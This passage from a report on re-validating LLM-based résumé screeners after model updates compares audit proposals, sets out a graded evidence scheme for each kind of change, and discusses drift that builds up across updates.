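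Facchini recommends that deployers treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as the trigger for a new audit, not as a matter for the IT department. The cost of auditing then depends on the provider's release schedule. This approach misses unannounced changes, such as the one that may have shifted Claude Fable 5.1's preferences, and OpenAI's fingerprints changed too often to be a useful sign of them.

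Chishti and colleagues give the deployer more of the work. Their release gates enforce a "production contract", the deployer's list of what the application requires of the model. An employer might define risk categories for résumés with career gaps, foreign qualifications or unusual layouts, and require that a career gap alone never changes a score by more than a few points.

This is the only proposal that starts from the deployer's own use, but the deployer has to write the tests, and they cover only failures that somebody anticipated. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to measure coverage. In the drug experiment, for example, versions with false-positive rates above 5% passed a stored benchmark in 4 of 20 runs, and the benchmark contained none of the scenarios in which they exceeded 5%. A gate also can't block an update that the provider has already applied.

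Audits at fixed intervals, such as New York City's annual one, don't depend on anyone noticing a change. If a change comes at a random time of year, it goes undetected for an average of six months under annual audits, and about 500 people apply to the employer in the example during that time. Quarterly audits would cut that number to about 125 but cost four times as much.

| Proposal | Main cost | Blind spot |
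|---|---|---|
| Audit of a model class | Thousands of calls for each model | How large the effect is in the current model, and where it appears |
| Audit after a known change | Rises with the provider's release schedule | Changes that nobody announces |
| Contracts, risk categories and gates | Writing the test cases and running them repeatedly | Failures that nobody anticipated, and updates already in force |
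| Audit at fixed intervals | Regular work even if nothing has changed | Everything between two audits |

An employer that rents its model needs to respond to announced changes and check regularly for unannounced ones. This check can be much smaller than a full audit. For instance, the employer could rescore 100 saved résumés each week and do more work only if the scores have changed.

### A graded scheme for the résumé screener

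The scheme below is a synthesis of the evidence on model changes, not a published standard. A changed pipeline can qualify in two ways. It can *inherit* the old validity evidence if its scores are close enough to the validated ones to stand in for them. Otherwise it must *requalify* on its own evidence, mainly its scores for past hires whose performance is on record.

| Change | Minimum evidence | Who supplies it | Decisions in the meantime |
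|---|---|---|---|
| Logging change | Proof that the model gets identical requests and that the same code handles its answers | The engineers who run the screener | Continue as before |
| Prompt edit | An expert's review of the wording; the anchor test; overlap and group selection rates on stored applications | The employer or its vendor, with someone who knows the job | The old prompt stays in use |
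| Patch from the same family | The same tests with the new model, plus rescored past hires and a side-by-side run | The employer or vendor; the provider keeps both snapshots available | The old snapshot decides |
| New provider | Requalification: validity among past hires, expert review of the model's reasons, and group selection rates | The employer, or a vendor that pools several customers' data | The old model decides; if it is gone, recruiters do |
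| Detected silent update | Stored applications rescored at once, then the evidence for a patch, or for a new provider if the scores have moved beyond the margins | The employer or vendor; the provider explains what changed, if it will | A validated fallback model or recruiters take over |

For a **logging change**, an engineer can check that the text and settings sent to the model for a few saved applications match byte for byte before and after the change, and that the code that turns answers into scores is the same. Comparing the model's answers would prove little, because they vary even when the requests are identical. If the change asks the model to add an explanation for the log, the request differs, and the change counts as a prompt edit.

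**Prompt edits** deserve more suspicion than they usually get. In the experiment by Castleman and colleagues, just rewording the prompt made Gemma much worse at picking the better software engineer. An edit that only fixes the output format should pass easily. An edit to the rubric changes what the score means, so the pipeline should be requalified. If the edit gives the model something new to read, such as cover letters, the stored cases must include it. Sun and colleagues likewise add scenarios for every new input.

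A **patch from the same family** must meet the same standard as any other model change. Mistral Small 3.2 looked like a minor update, yet it could barely tell research proposals apart. Few patches may qualify by inheritance. All three updates that Zhang and Yang tested would have failed the screener's 10-point margin for overlap, since each added at least 12 points of turnover beyond normal variation. Results may differ for résumés, but an employer should plan for requalification whenever the model changes.

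Requalifying the model is hard for an employer that makes 100 hires a year, because the validity test needs about 320 hires. An employer with fewer than that can provisionally accept a model that passes the other tests, and add each year's hires to the comparison.

Switching to a **new provider** is similar, but the old evidence and any knowledge of how the model family behaves count for less. A software vendor can gather new evidence more easily than a single employer. With ten customers of this size, it would collect 1,000 rated hires a year and could test a model once for all ten, provided a job analysis shows that the jobs are alike.

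A **silent update** is different because the unvalidated model is already making decisions. The number of people affected depends on how often the employer checks. About 20 people will have applied since the last clean result if checks are weekly, and about 80 if they are monthly. Recruiters should first review the applicants the screener rejected, because the others still have an interview to come.

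Until the new model qualifies, the employer can switch to a second validated model, ideally one with published weights that it runs on its own machines. Without one, it has to hand the decisions to people, just as Sun and colleagues' method refers every case to a human when no validated version exists. Recruiters' decisions may be no more valid than the changed model's, though, so this handover should be brief.

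### Would this freeze pipelines on worse models?

An employer that requires evidence for every new model may keep an old one while its competitors switch to better ones. In the drug experiment, continual validation approved 117 of 198 updates. Of the 81 it refused, 62 truly exceeded the limit and 19 were too close to the limit to classify. The final versions were 82% as good at detecting equivalent drugs as those approved by an ideal gatekeeper that knew the true error rates. In the shopping-app experiment, the corresponding figure was 96%. With a fifth as many simulated studies per scenario, the method refused 17 valid updates to the drug analyst, and the drug experiment's figure fell from 82% to 74%.

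A strict test rejects more acceptable models when data are scarce, and the employer has far less data than a simulator can produce. With 100 rated hires, a model as valid as the old one has about a 39% chance of passing the test that rules out a fall in validity from 0.30 to 0.20. A model with a validity of 0.40 has about an 88% chance. The test therefore rejects many models that would bring little benefit, but few that would bring a large one.

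When it does hold back a large improvement, the employer misses out on better applicants. If the better model's advantage of 0.10 held among all applicants, its top 30% would perform about 0.12 standard deviations better on average than the old model's. Provisional acceptance reduces that loss. So does allowing a model to requalify instead of inherit, because requalifying doesn't require it to resemble its predecessor. An improvement like the new Gemma's would fail to inherit but could well requalify. Providers also retire old models, so an employer that rents its model can delay a change but rarely avoid it.

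### Small changes that add up

A more serious objection is that an employer could accept a series of small changes and end up with a very different screener. Suppose each of three updates widens the gap between the two groups' selection rates by 2 percentage points. Each update is within the example's margin of 2.7 points, but together they widen the gap by 6 points.

| Version | Selection rates | Ratio | Gap compared with the previous version | Gap compared with the original |
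|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% and 28% | 0.875 | | |
| After update 1 | 33% and 27% | 0.82 | 2 points wider | 2 points wider |
| After update 2 | 34% and 26% | 0.76 | 2 points wider | 4 points wider |
| After update 3 | 35% and 25% | 0.71 | 2 points wider | 6 points wider |

An employer that compares each version with its predecessor accepts all three updates and ends up well below the four-fifths threshold, while one that compares each version with the original stops at the second update.

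*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for evaluating whole AI systems instead of single models, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. It measures drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes. If ten updates each change 5% of outcomes, the last version may differ from the original in anywhere from none to half of the cases, because later changes can reverse earlier ones or add to them. The employer can easily measure the total difference directly on the permanent set, as long as it keeps the original version's results.

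Sun and colleagues compare every version with the same reference analysis so that the room for error between the reference and the limit doesn't shrink with each update, and small increases in error can't build up unnoticed. For the screener, the validated model's saved scores can serve as the reference, even after the provider has retired that model.

Even with a fixed baseline, the risk of wrongly approving at least one update grows as updates accumulate. If every proposed update is slightly worse than acceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes exceeds one half after 14 updates. The total risk can be held to 5% by giving the *r*th update a share proportional to 1/*r*², but this raises the number of rated hires needed from about 320 per update to 380 for the first, 550 for the second and 650 for the third. Few employers could sustain that for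 long, so there is good reason to combine several edits into one update and test them together.

The validation also has to account for failed attempts. If an engineer tries ten prompts on the same past hires and keeps the one with the highest correlation, that prompt may have scored highest only because it happens to suit those people. Sun and colleagues simulate new data for every update, but the employer gets only about 100 new rated hires a year. It could develop prompts on the older hires and save the most recent year's hires for the final test.

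The original baseline will also become outdated as the job and the applicants change. The employer can replace it when a new model has requalified on enough outcome data to estimate its validity directly. Passing a comparison with the old scores is not enough, because an employer that reset the baseline after every pass would again be comparing each version only with its predecessor.
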